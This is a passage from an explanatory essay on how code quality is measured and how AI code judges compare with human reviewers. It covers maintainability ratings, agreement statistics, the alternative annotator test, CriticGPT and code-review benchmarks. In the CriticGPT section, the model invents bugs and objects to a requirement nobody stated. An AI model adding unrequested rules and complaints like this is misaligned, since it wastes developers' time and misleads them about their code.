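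Other experiments measure only understanding, by asking questions about code or timing people as they read it. In one that Sjøberg and colleagues describe, 24 students and professionals answered questions about open-source programs. Neither oversized classes nor oversized methods had an effect on their own, but code with both took longer to understand and led to more wrong answers. In another, developers read code faster when it followed certain rules, such as limits on nested conditions. Chowdhury and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the code that broke the rules was also much longer, so length alone could explain the slower reading.

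People's ratings of how understandable code is are much easier to collect than measurements of how well they understand it, but the ratings can be biased. In the first anchoring experiment by Wyrich and colleagues, a made-up score shifted students' ratings without detectably changing their understanding. A judge that reproduces such ratings perfectly will reproduce that bias too.

### What a revert rate can reveal

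A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. At the company studied by He and colleagues, output per developer doubled while the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. But the researchers estimate that the number of reverts per developer still grew 1.4-fold, while pull requests grew 1.8-fold. A team that used to produce 1,000 pull requests and 20 reverts a month would now produce 1,800 pull requests and 28 reverts. Its revert rate would fall from 2% to about 1.6%, but its users and developers would have eight more failures a month to deal with.

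The flat rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If AI had added many changes that immediately broke things, developers would have had to remove many of them.

However, developers often repair a bad change instead of undoing it, especially once other work depends on it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues had no access to the company's defect records, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones. They checked what developers worked on in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features. This is mildly reassuring, but the check misses fixes by other developers and bugs that took longer to appear.

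The revert rate can also count good code as bad, because a company may undo a well-written change after a customer cancels the feature. It can miss hard-to-read code too, since developers rarely revert a working function just because its variables are called `a`, `b` and `c`.

### The tidy file nobody touches

Suppose the online shop has two files of equal length. One converts currencies, is very clear, and has not been changed since it was added. The other applies discounts. It is a tangle of special cases, and the marketing department asks for a new one almost every week. Over a year, developers edit the discount file 50 times, at three hours per edit, and introduce ten bugs. The currency file has no edits and no bugs.

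Most raters would prefer the currency file, and the bug counts seem to support them, but half of the gap in bugs comes from the constant editing of the discount file rather than the quality of its code. If a programmer rewrote the discount file so well that each edit took two hours and caused half as many bugs, it would still produce five bugs a year, against none for the currency file.

Bugs per edit would be a fairer measure, but the currency file has had no edits, so the rate can't be calculated. Its clarity might save somebody a day's work five years from now, or it might never save any. Until somebody changes the file, maintenance records can't confirm or refute the raters' praise.

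The value of cleaning up a file also depends on how often people edit it. If rewriting the discount file takes 40 hours and saves 50 hours of editing a year, the time saved will match the time spent after about ten months. Spending the same 40 hours on an equally tangled file that nobody edits would save no time. According to *Technical Debt Friction for Maintenance Prioritization* (2026), a few files typically receive a large share of all changes, and CodeScene's tools account for this by calculating a separate average Code Health for them. *Industrial Code Quality Benchmarks* (2024) treats code smells in these files as the most expensive.

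Bad code can also have a clean record because developers avoid changing it. A developer who dreads the discount file might copy part of it into a new file and add the next special case there. The extra hours would then be recorded under the new file. Sjøberg and colleagues looked for this kind of copying in their four systems and found that it depended on a file's size, not on how many smells the file had for its length, so avoidance probably didn't distort their result.

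### Who will maintain it, and when

Outcomes are known too late to help with most decisions about AI. Participants in *Echoes of AI* programmed between October 2024 and January 2025. When the results came out in July 2025, coding agents were already replacing the tools the participants had used. If a study follows today's AI-written code for five years, its results will come out in 2031, when few people will still be using the models that wrote the code.

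The same code can also be easy for one maintainer and hard for another. Sjøberg and colleagues cite an experiment that compared two designs for the same program. Junior and intermediate consultants did better when control was concentrated in one place, and senior consultants did better when it was spread across many parts. In their comparison of maintainability metrics, Borg and colleagues cite their own finding that developers who had written little of a file took longer to resolve tasks in its worst-rated code. A file may therefore have an excellent record only while its original author maintains it.

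When AI does the maintenance, hours of human work become a poorer measure of cost. Researchers have begun to count tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes and that users usually pay for. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites earlier work in which models needed more input tokens for files with low Code Health. When the analysis adjusted for length, the link remained in Java and C++ but largely disappeared in a smaller set of Python files with higher Code Health. The paper also cites a finding that AI tools are more likely to introduce defects into low-scoring code. Based on such results, CodeScene's researchers now present the score as a guide to what AI can work on safely, as the title of *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) suggests.

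If that holds up, much of what makes code easy for people will make it easy for models too, though there may be exceptions. In *Echoes of AI*, 79% of the AI users' programs had new comments, compared with 54% of the others. The researchers thought that the superficial comments typical of AI-generated code could help a model make later changes but would be of little use to a human reader. A team could end up with code that its AI tools can change easily but that engineers can change only very slowly when those tools fail.

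## What it means to outperform a human judge of code

A company that says its AI judge outperforms human reviewers may mean that the judge agrees with a panel of experts more often than a single engineer does, that it finds more bugs, or only that customers preferred its comments. One could also argue that no such claim can be true, because people define what good code is and so nothing can recognise it better than they can.

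### The argument that a machine can only tie

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Good code is whatever people judge to be good.
2. So a verdict on code is right exactly when it matches human judgment.
3. People's own verdicts always match human judgment.
4. So a machine can equal people at best.

Researchers who test AI judges often accept something like the opening premise. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) write in *AltRA-Test* that many tasks have no true answer to check labels against, and that in those tasks "human judgment defines the correct label". They contrast such tasks with checking whether code runs.

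Judging code includes both kinds of task. The shop's rules set the price of a four-kilogram express parcel within the UK at £16, so a panel that unanimously approved a function returning £20 would be wrong. Readability is closer to what the premise describes. If every engineer who ever opens a file finds it easy to read, it's hard to say what would make it unreadable.

Maintainability falls somewhere in between. ISO/IEC 25010 defines it by how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can change the product, so it depends on how those people perform, not on their opinions of the code. If ten engineers call a file easy to change and then each spend two days on a change that should take an hour, they were wrong about the file. People do decide what matters, such as whether maintainability should count for more than speed, but a measurement can still be more accurate than their judgment.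 In the same way, people decided how long a metre is, and a tape measure is still more accurate than a guess at the length of a room.

The problem with the next step is that "human judgment" could mean one reviewer's verdict today, the same reviewer's verdict next month, or the consensus of a team. When graders in the study by Messer and colleagues unknowingly marked the same assignment twice, nearly all of them changed at least one grade. If every human verdict were right by definition, that assignment would have deserved both sets of grades. Most people would avoid this contradiction by treating the consensus as the standard.

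When the standard is the raters' consensus, individual raters can fail to meet it. Schnappinger (2023), in *On Machine Learning Assisted Software Maintainability Assessments*, calculated how often the raters in the 2020 maintainability dataset matched its consensus labels. The average rater matched them 70% of the time on the four-point scale for overall maintainability. A machine that matched them 80% of the time would be better than the average rater by the raters' own standard.

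The argument is right only in that nobody can state a panel's opinion better than the panel itself. This limit applies only when that opinion is the standard, so a machine could still be better than the whole panel at predicting how long a change will take.

### Five claims that a machine is better

| Claim | How to test it | How a poor judge could still win |
|---|---|---|
| It is closer to the consensus than an average rater | Score the machine and each rater against the other raters' combined verdict | By sharing the panel's mistakes |
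| It is more consistent with itself | Have both judge the same code twice without knowing it | By refusing everything |
| It predicts outcomes better | Compare verdicts with later defects or with the time that changes take | By guessing which files people edit most |
| It finds more real defects | Count confirmed bugs and false alarms | By finding ten trivial bugs and missing a serious one |
| Experts prefer its reviews | Show experts two reviews of the same code without naming the reviewers | By writing persuasively |

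Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. Self-consistency is the easiest for a machine to achieve, since even a program that only counts lines will give the same file the same verdict every time. Consistency still matters, because inconsistency limits a single reviewer's accuracy just as disagreement between two reviewers limits their average accuracy. A reviewer who reverses 20% of their accept-or-refuse verdicts on a second look must be wrong at least 10% of the time, averaged over both looks.

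Blind comparison can use experts to decide whether a machine is better than experts because checking a finding is often much easier than making it. A reviewer could read the shipping function several times without noticing that "uk" in lower case gets the £12 rate, yet confirm it within seconds of reading a comment that points it out. Experts can therefore recognise some reviews as better than their own, but they're less reliable when a claim is hard to check, such as a warning that a design will cause trouble in three years.

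### Better than whom

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives the example of a model that scores 70 on an exam while three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but loses to two of the three people. A model might likewise outperform human code reviewers on average only because a few careless reviewers lower that average.

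It is hard to compare a machine fairly with the best human reviewer, because picking the top scorer rewards luck as well as skill. If ten reviewers are each right 80% of the time and each judges 50 patches, the highest score among them will typically be about 88%. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to pick the best reviewer on one set of patches and test that person against the machine on another.

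For some questions, such as whether a project has merged a patch, the maintainers' decision is the answer, so a machine can't outperform them. It could still judge better than they did whether the patch should have been merged, for instance by finding a bug that they missed. It could also predict the project's decisions better than a maintainer working alone. In METR's study, maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged, though standards may have changed in between.

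The result also depends on how much time and information each side gets. An AI agent that can run the tests and search the whole project for an hour has a large advantage over a person who gets ten minutes and a printout. A test of skill should give both the same material and the same time. If a team wants to know which would serve it better, each should work under realistic conditions, including the time pressure the human reviewer would face. Both comparisons are useful, but people often quote a result from one as if it came from the other.

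By late 2026, human reviewers may be using AI themselves, as most of the developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues had done. A study that doesn't control for this could be comparing a model with a person who is repeating another model's comments.

### How well could a perfect judge score?

Most tests of AI judges measure agreement with people, often as a correlation. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated. The highest possible correlation in such a test is usually well below 1.

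Assume that each piece of code has a true quality, and that every rating is this quality plus random noise. Let the quality and the noise each have a variance of 1. A perfect judge always reports the true quality, and its correlation with a single rater is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1}} \approx 0.71$$

Even a judge that makes no mistakes will correlate imperfectly with a human reviewer whose scores are noisy. If two ordinary reviewers correlate at only 0.5 with each other, an AI judge that correlates at 0.6 with one of them agrees with that reviewer more closely than the other reviewer does, even though 0.6 may look mediocre.

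Averaging nine raters cuts the variance of the noise to 1/9. The perfect judge's correlation with their mean is then 0.95, while a tenth rater's is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + 1)(1 + 1/9)}} \approx 0.67$$

So the test works well here, and the perfect judge clearly beats the person. In the same model, a panel is harder to beat than any one of its members. One rater's scores have a correlation of 0.71 with true quality, and the mean of three raters' scores has a correlation of 0.87. A machine with a correlation of 0.80 would therefore beat any one of these raters but lose to the mean of three.

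The test breaks down if the raters share a bias. Perhaps they all like heavily commented code, whether or not the comments help anyone to change it. Let each rating now be the true quality, plus 0.8 times the amount of commenting, plus noise. The amount of commenting also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to quality. The perfect judge's correlation with the mean of nine such raters is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.8^2 + 1/9}} \approx 0.76$$

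| Judge | Correlation with the mean of nine biased raters | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| A tenth rater with the same bias and the usual noise | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| A machine with the same bias and no noise | 0.97 | 0.78 |

A company that compared these judges by their agreement with the panel would conclude that the perfect judge was no better than an ordinary reviewer, and would buy the biased machine. Hiring more raters with the same bias wouldn't help, because the biased machine's score would approach 1 while the perfect judge's couldn't exceed 0.78.

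The biased machine still tracks true quality better than any single member of the panel does (0.78 against 0.62), because it applies their shared taste without their day-to-day variation.

### A formula that beats the person it imitates

Psychologists found cases of this long before language models. Clinicians often combine several pieces of information, such as test scores, into a diagnosis. A researcher can collect many of one clinician's diagnoses, fit a formula that predicts them from the same information, and compare the formula's accuracy with the clinician's. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out when the formula should be more accurate, then tested the idea on clinicians' diagnoses. The formulas were generally more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, even when Goldberg built them from a small set of cases and tested them on new ones.

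The formula wins if whatever it fails to capture about the clinician is mostly noise. Say it correlates 0.8 with the clinician's verdicts. The clinician's accuracy, measured as a correlation with the truth, then splits into two parts:

$$r_{\text{clinician}} = 0.8 \times r_{\text{formula}} + 0.6 \times r_{\text{remainder}}$$

The remainder is the part of the verdicts that the formula doesn't explain, and its weight is 0.6 because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If the clinician's accuracy is 0.40 and the remainder is pure noise, the formula's accuracy is 0.40 ÷ 0.8 = 0.50, which is higher than the clinician's. But if the remainder contains real insight and correlates 0.30 with the truth, the formula's accuracy is only (0.40 − 0.18) ÷ 0.8, or about 0.28.

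For code, the part of a reviewer's scores that a formula can't explain could easily be the valuable part. Eli, the invented reviewer from earlier, might give a patch a low score because another function already does the same job. A formula based on line counts and branches can't detect that duplication, so it would discard his low score as noise. A language model can read the code, so it might keep some of his insight, but only if it can see the other function.

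In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes makes a broader case that formulas are better than intuition at predicting a number, such as a graduate student's grades, from other numbers. This is true even of some formulas whose weights come from imitating a judge. The studies could show who was right because they had a measure other than the judges' opinions, such as the grades. If Goldberg had scored the formulas only on how well they matched the clinicians, he couldn't have discovered that they were better.

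### The alternative annotator test

Often a team has no such outcome to check against, only its engineers' verdicts. It can still ask whether an AI judge could take one engineer's place. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to answer this. "Annotator" is their word for anyone who labels items. The test needs at least three people, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. With engineers judging patches, it would work like this:

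1. Set aside one engineer, say Ann, and keep her colleagues' verdicts.
2. For each patch, see whether Ann or the model agrees with more of the colleagues. The closer one gets a point, and both get a point if they tie.
3. Reduce Ann's share of points by an allowance, because the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 percentage points if the people are experts, 15 if they are skilled workers and 10 if they are crowd workers.
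4. Use a significance test to check that the model's share is higher than Ann's reduced share.
5. Do the same for every other engineer, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance makes a large difference. Suppose that on 200 patches, Ann is closer to her colleagues on 40, the model is closer on 20, and they tie on 140. Ties count for both, so Ann gets a point on 90% of the patches and the model on 80%. The allowance then takes 20 points off Ann's score, leaving her with 70%, so the model beats her even though she was closer twice as often. Passing means that the model is good enough to be worth the savings, but it doesn't mean that the model is better than Ann.

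Calderon and colleagues also proved that a judge gets the highest possible score by always giving the panel's majority verdict on yes-or-no questions and the panel's mean on numerical ratings. A judge that spots a mistake shared by the whole panel loses points for saying so, just as the perfect judge did against the biased raters.

Lopsided verdicts are a problem here, as they were for kappa. In one dataset, experts rated whether summaries were consistent with the original text, and the majority verdict was 5 out of 5 for 89% of the summaries. Mistral-7B, a small model, passed on this question mainly because it also often answered 5. A program that always answered 5 would have passed too. Most submitted patches are acceptable, so a model that approves everything could do well in code review for the same reason. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare verdicts.

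They describe two variants that are closer to the claims people want to make about code. To test whether a model *outperforms* people, researchers drop the allowance and score both the model and the people against known answers, such as confirmed bugs. If a project has a single trusted maintainer, researchers can compare how well the model and less experienced reviewers match the maintainer's verdicts. The choice of reviewers then matters a great deal, because a model can look impressive next to people who don't know the project.

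The original experiments used six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt wording.

Omar and colleagues published a successor in November 2026 that doesn't need the same people to label every item. That would suit research on code, where each engineer usually rates only a small share of the files. The new test repeatedly draws three human verdicts on each item, swaps one for the model's, and checks whether the three now agree less. By default, the model passes if we can be statistically confident that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%.

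With standard prompts, 18 models tested on 20 datasets passed in 71 of 201 combinations. In 49 of those 71 passes, agreement rose when the model replaced a person. Choosing the best prompt for each model raised the number of passes to 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets.

One of the datasets, a set of labelled photographs, had known answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the combinations of model and prompt that passed the test were also accurate. The average person was 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. That's good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right, but little evidence about cases where they share a mistake, which no test based only on human verdicts can detect.

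The test is also uninformative when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the agreement between people (Krippendorff's alpha) fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. The graders in the study by Messer and colleagues fell below 0.2 on elegance and readability, and a model that answered at random might have been an acceptable replacement for one of them.

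Neither set of experiments included ratings of code quality, so they can't settle whether today's models would pass as code reviewers.

### The rule that beat the experts

*Human-level ordinal maintainability prediction based on static code metrics* (Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner, 2021) directly compares programs with human experts at rating how maintainable code is. The programs were trained to predict the experts' consensus labels in the researchers' 2020 dataset. They received only metrics computed from the code, and several of the best used just five, four of which measured size. On the four-point scale, the most accurate program matched 73% of the labels, against 70% for the average expert, though the experts were slightly ahead on kappa (0.53 against 0.51). The paper concludes that the programs had reached the level of an average expert.

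Bertrand, Ciappelloni and colleagues, in *Replication and Extension of Schnappinger’s Study on Human-level Ordinal Maintainability Prediction*, repeated the work on the 304 files that are public. They simplified the labels to "maintainable" or "not maintainable" and added a much cruder competitor, which calls a file maintainable if it has no more than about 275 lines. In their 2024 comparison of metrics, Borg and colleagues then put the trained program, the line rule and CodeScene's Code Health in one table with the experts:

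| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained program | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Code Health of 9 or more | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 275 lines or fewer | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average expert | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

The figures for how well experienced engineers judge maintainability don't measure the same things as the other figures. This difference accounts for most of the wide margin by which counting lines appears to beat the engineers.

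The expert accuracy of 0.70 comes from the four-point scale, where an expert who says "strongly agree" counts as wrong if the label is "weakly agree". The programs had to choose between only two answers. For the two-answer version, Schnappinger gives the experts a precision, recall and F-score of 0.881 each. He pooled the results for both answers before calculating these scores, which makes all three equal to accuracy. His figures for a program that calls every file maintainable confirm this, because he lists its recall as 0.79, although its recall for maintainable files alone would be 1. So the experts' accuracy on the two-answer version was about 0.88.

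That also undermines the F1 column, which compares the experts' accuracy with the programs' F1 for maintainable files. About 78% of the files were maintainable, so a judge who rated every file maintainable would also have an F1 of 0.88.

The AUC column has a similar flaw. The line count's AUC of 0.95 reflects every cutoff, since files can be ranked by length. The experts' 0.83 apparently comes from verdicts reduced to yes or no, which allow only one cutoff. When Bertrand and colleagues scored the line rule at its fixed cutoff, its AUC was 0.84.

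We can use the experts' accuracy and AUC to estimate roughly how often they made each kind of mistake. For a yes-or-no judge, AUC is the average of the share of maintainable files the judge approves and the share of unmaintainable files the judge catches. Since 78% of the files were maintainable, the experts must have approved about 92% of the maintainable files and caught about 74% of the unmaintainable ones.

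| Judge | Accuracy | Unmaintainable files caught | Maintainable files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained program | 0.92 | 81% | 5% |
| Code Health of 9 or more | 0.93 | 77% | 3% |
| 275 lines or fewer | 0.91 | 71% | 3% |
| Average expert | 0.88 | about 74% | about 8% |
| Approving everything | 0.78 | 0% | 0% |

On these figures, the line rule caught slightly fewer of the bad files than the average expert, but it did better overall because it raised fewer false alarms. Only the trained program was clearly better than the average expert at both.

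### Was the contest fair?

Even the corrected table compares results on different sets of files, because Schnappinger scored the experts on all 519 labelled files, while the programs' results come from only the 304 public ones. Several other features of the comparison favoured one side or the other.

The choice of files favoured the programs. The projects contained more than 15,000 files, too many to label, so Schnappinger and colleagues used 162 metrics to sort them into groups and took a larger share of the small, unusual groups. In one project, they expected this to select four files from a group of ten, where random sampling would select one. This was a sensible way to find interesting code, but it over-represented files with extreme metrics, which are the easiest to tell apart using metrics.

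The scoring favoured the experts, because each expert's own vote helped to decide the consensus. If three people flip coins, each will match the majority 75% of the time, while a fourth person flipping a coin will match it only half the time. Most files had about three raters, so this advantage was probably considerable. Scoring each expert only against the other raters would be fairer and probably widen the programs' lead.

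Neither Bertrand and colleagues nor Borg and colleagues explain where the figure of 275 lines comes from. If somebody chose it because it worked well on these files, the rule's accuracy of 0.91 is too high, but it can't be too high by much, since there was only one number to adjust. A program that Bertrand and colleagues trained on size alone also had an AUC of 0.95 on files it hadn't seen.

A bigger worry is that these results may not carry over to other projects. Of the 66 unmaintainable files in the public set, 43 come from a single program, the 3D modelling tool Art of Illusion. When Bertrand and colleagues tested their programs only on projects left out of the training data, the best AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.90. The line rule's average AUC across the five projects was 0.67. That average is very unstable, because one project had one unmaintainable file and another had two, but it gives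 no reason to trust the same cutoff on every project.

The questionnaire may also have helped the line rule. One question was whether the class should be split up, and the answers correlated strongly with the ratings of overall maintainability (−0.74). Because the form drew attention to size, some raters may have given length more weight than they would in an ordinary review.

The 2024 comparison came from people with ties to CodeScene, including its founder, who is the main developer of Code Health. Their product came out near the top. Still, they published their data and the awkward finding that counting lines does almost as well. They argue for Code Health on the grounds that it helps developers see what to fix, while a line count shows only that a file is long.

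### What the line rule proves

The result refutes the argument that a machine can only tie with people. A line count uses no knowledge of programming, yet it can match the experts' consensus about as well as the average expert does, and probably better. That consensus depends heavily on code length, and individual experts' judgments vary around it in a way that a line count does not.

For the same reason, "outperforms the average expert" can be a very weak claim. Like the Maintainability Index, the rule doesn't measure whether the shipping function's names make sense or its prices are right. Nobody has shown that it beats the best expert, or three experts together. The labels record opinions, so the result doesn't show that files the rule approves take less time to change. An AI judge should at least beat the line count on such labels before anyone credits it with understanding code.

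The rule is also much less useful for finer distinctions. On the four-point scale, the programs that Bertrand and colleagues trained on size alone had an average squared error of 0.35, against 0.27 for those that used all 33 metrics. When the programs predicted the average of the experts' opinions instead of the most common one, the errors were 0.27 and 0.18, a slightly wider gap. Reviewers mostly face even finer questions. The one-line shipping function and the version with named constants are both far below 275 lines, so both pass, and the rule can't help anyone choose between them.

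## AI judges at finding errors in code

A reviewer who notices that the one-line shipping function charges the overseas rate for "uk" in lower case can prove it by running `shipping_cost(1, "uk", False)`, which returns 12 instead of 5. Running the code can't prove that the function is hard to read, so a reviewer who thinks so has to rely on colleagues agreeing.

An AI judge can therefore show an advantage over people most easily by finding bugs. If ten engineers have approved the function and a model reports the problem, anyone can run that line and see that the model is right about what the code does. Whether "uk" can ever reach the function depends on the rest of the program, which somebody can usually check.

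### How many bugs one person finds

Human reviewers leave a lot of room for improvement. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) had 32 professional programmers look for faults in three programs of at most 365 lines. The programmers worked for NASA and the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation and averaged ten years' experience. The programs contained 28 known faults, most of them real mistakes by the original authors.

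Each programmer checked one program by reading its code and comparing it with the specification, another by running it on inputs chosen from the specification, and a third by running it on inputs meant to execute every line. On average they found 49.8% of a program's faults, but thought they had found 75%. Individual results ranged from none of the faults to all of them.

Reading found 16 percentage points more of the faults than the other two methods, even though the code had no comments. Combined with the overall average, that gap implies that an experienced person reading code found about 60% of the known faults. Readers also estimated their own performance most accurately. Years of experience correlated only weakly (0.22) with the number of faults found.

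Security holes seem no easier to find. When researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

The NASA sessions averaged nearly three hours. A reviewer who skims a pull request between meetings probably finds less than 60% of its bugs, although modern tools catch some simple mistakes before the review.

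### CriticGPT against paid reviewers

In 2024 OpenAI set a model against human reviewers on the same code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that wrote critiques of short pieces of Python by ChatGPT. It is very old by the standards of December 2026, but its design deals with a problem that affects every such comparison, which is knowing what bugs there are to find. OpenAI trained and ran it as follows:

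1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to plant a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing AI critic missed it at least once in three attempts.
2. The same contractors ranked several critiques of the damaged code, including their own description.
3. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.
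4. For each new piece of code, the system produced 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest predicted rating, after adding a bonus for every problem it listed.

The bonus works like a dial. Turning it up produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs and also contain more false alarms.

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code and could run it and look things up. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

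Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than the human reviewers did, and raters preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63% of comparisons.

Both sets of bugs were biased. A contractor had already caught every natural bug, so the set excluded mistakes that people tend to overlook, which favoured the human reviewers. The planted bugs resembled most of CriticGPT's training data, which favoured CriticGPT, but contractors had chosen them partly because an AI critic sometimes missed them.

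McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the contractors did worse, starting with the most important: they wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes didn't know the Python libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard. The paper also grants that some people could surely beat the models. The result therefore shows that a 2024 model beat typical paid reviewers on short, isolated pieces of code, where nobody had to search a large project.

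CriticGPT's main weakness was that it invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would pass too, which would let an attacker read the files in it. But CriticGPT also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although nobody had asked for a way to write to them.

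Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted or edited the ones they didn't believe. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false alarms, but they contained more false alarms than critiques people wrote without help.

An early version of the critic did much worse on hard programming-contest problems. Contractors saw two solutions, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running either. The model's critiques did not significantly help them.

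### What a false alarm costs

Suppose 100 pull requests contain 20 bugs. Two AI reviewers each find 12 of them, but one makes 20 reports in total and the other makes 120. A developer takes 15 minutes to check a report, and catching a bug before the merge saves two hours of work later.

| | Careful reviewer | Noisy reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 60% | 10% |
| False alarms | 8 | 108 |
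| Time spent checking reports | 5 hours | 30 hours |
| Time saved by catching bugs | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Net result | 19 hours gained | 6 hours lost |

The two reviewers have the same recall, but the team would be better off without the noisy one. With these times, a report is worth checking only if it has at least a 12.5% chance of being right (15 minutes divided by two hours). The threshold is lower when bugs take longer to clean up. If each one were a security hole that took 20 hours, the threshold would fall to 1.25% and even the noisy reviewer would save 210 hours.

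Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, use a similar calculation for the reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex, its coding agent. They want comments that maximise

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where each $C$ is a cost. The last term covers the damage from a false alarm beyond the time spent checking it, such as a developer "fixing" code that worked. If that damage averaged another 15 minutes per false alarm, the careful reviewer's gain would shrink to 17 hours and the noisy reviewer's loss would grow to 33.

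OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. It makes the opposite choice for the automatic checks it uses while training models to write code, where catching as many mistakes as possible matters more and false alarms don't interrupt anyone.

### Tests without a human baseline

Many tests of AI judges don't include human reviewers, so they can show how often a model is wrong but not whether a person would have done better.

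In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to judge whether code correctly implemented a function's description. The models were tested on 2,686 Java and Python implementations, some written by people and some by the same eight models. Crupi and colleagues used tests to determine which implementations were correct, after removing problems whose tests an empty or dummy function could pass.

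GPT-4-turbo, a 2023 model, was the best judge. It approved 72% of the correct functions and 50% of the wrong ones in Java, compared with 46% and 35% in Python. Those figures correspond to an AUC of 0.61 for Java and about 0.56 for Python, where guessing gives 0.5. Several of the smaller models did no better than chance.

These models couldn't run the functions or see the rest of the project, and some of the functions depended on other code. The result is a good reason to distrust a 2023 model that approves code after one reading, but it is weak evidence about a 2026 agent that can open the other files and run the tests.

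*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as judges of generated code, repairs to faulty code, and tests. Models trained to reason before answering had a clear advantage. Even a relatively small model with this training, Qwen3-8B, could beat much larger models that lacked it. But the verdicts of all 26 models shifted when the order of the answers, the variable names or the comments in the code changed.

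Renaming the shipping function's inputs to `a`, `b` and `c` doesn't change the prices it calculates. If a model calls one version correct and the other incorrect, one verdict must be wrong. The same is true if the only difference is a comment falsely claiming that the code accepts any spelling of a country. A misleading comment might fool a human reviewer too, but people are unlikely to prefer a program because they saw it first. A team can catch this order bias in a model by asking it twice, with the programs swapped, and ignoring any verdict that changes.

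### Real pull requests

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on complete pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. A language model searched old review discussions for problems that had led to changes, and five graduate students checked the resulting lists. The final set had 500 pull requests with at least one problem and 500 with none. The AI reviewers commented on the original code, and another model checked which of the listed problems they had mentioned. That model agreed with human checkers about 90% of the time.

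These are the results for four of the models, all using the same review tool:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Recall for problems in what the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.7% | 35.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.7% | 23.2% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 27.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 14.9% | 19.7% | 37.5% |

GPT-5, from August 2025, found nearly two thirds of the functional errors in the code. It did much worse on suggestions about structure and maintainability, which human reviewers often disagree about anyway. At the prices in the worked example, its precision would be just high enough to make its comments worth reading.

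GPT-5's 65% can't be compared directly with the roughly 60% that Basili and Selby's readers found, because the two lists of faults aren't comparable. Zeng and colleagues' list consists largely of problems that human reviewers had raised, so the benchmark can't score those reviewers fairly.

The true precision may be higher than the table shows, because a real bug that isn't on the list counts as a false alarm. Zeng and colleagues inspected 100 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's false alarms about what the code does. They attributed 48% to ignoring the surrounding code, 17% to treating any large change as a risk, 16% to vague advice and 13% to not knowing the project's conventions. But they were looking for the causes of mistakes, and none of their main categories covered complaints that turned out to be right.

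Measured precision also depends on how many of the pull requests have a listed problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision was between 30% and 44% on the half that had one, but only 17% overall, because every comment on the half without one counted as false.

The models were also inconsistent. When one model reviewed the same pull requests five times, only 27 of the roughly 950 listed problems appeared in all five runs. Zeng and colleagues used this variation by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten reviews of each pull request and merge them into one. Recall rose from 13.9% to 30.4%, while precision stayed at about 17%. A single review therefore understates what even a small model can find.

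Low scores on this benchmark partly reflect how little computing the models used to review each pull request. A review by Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, cost about half a cent.

### When the judge can run the code

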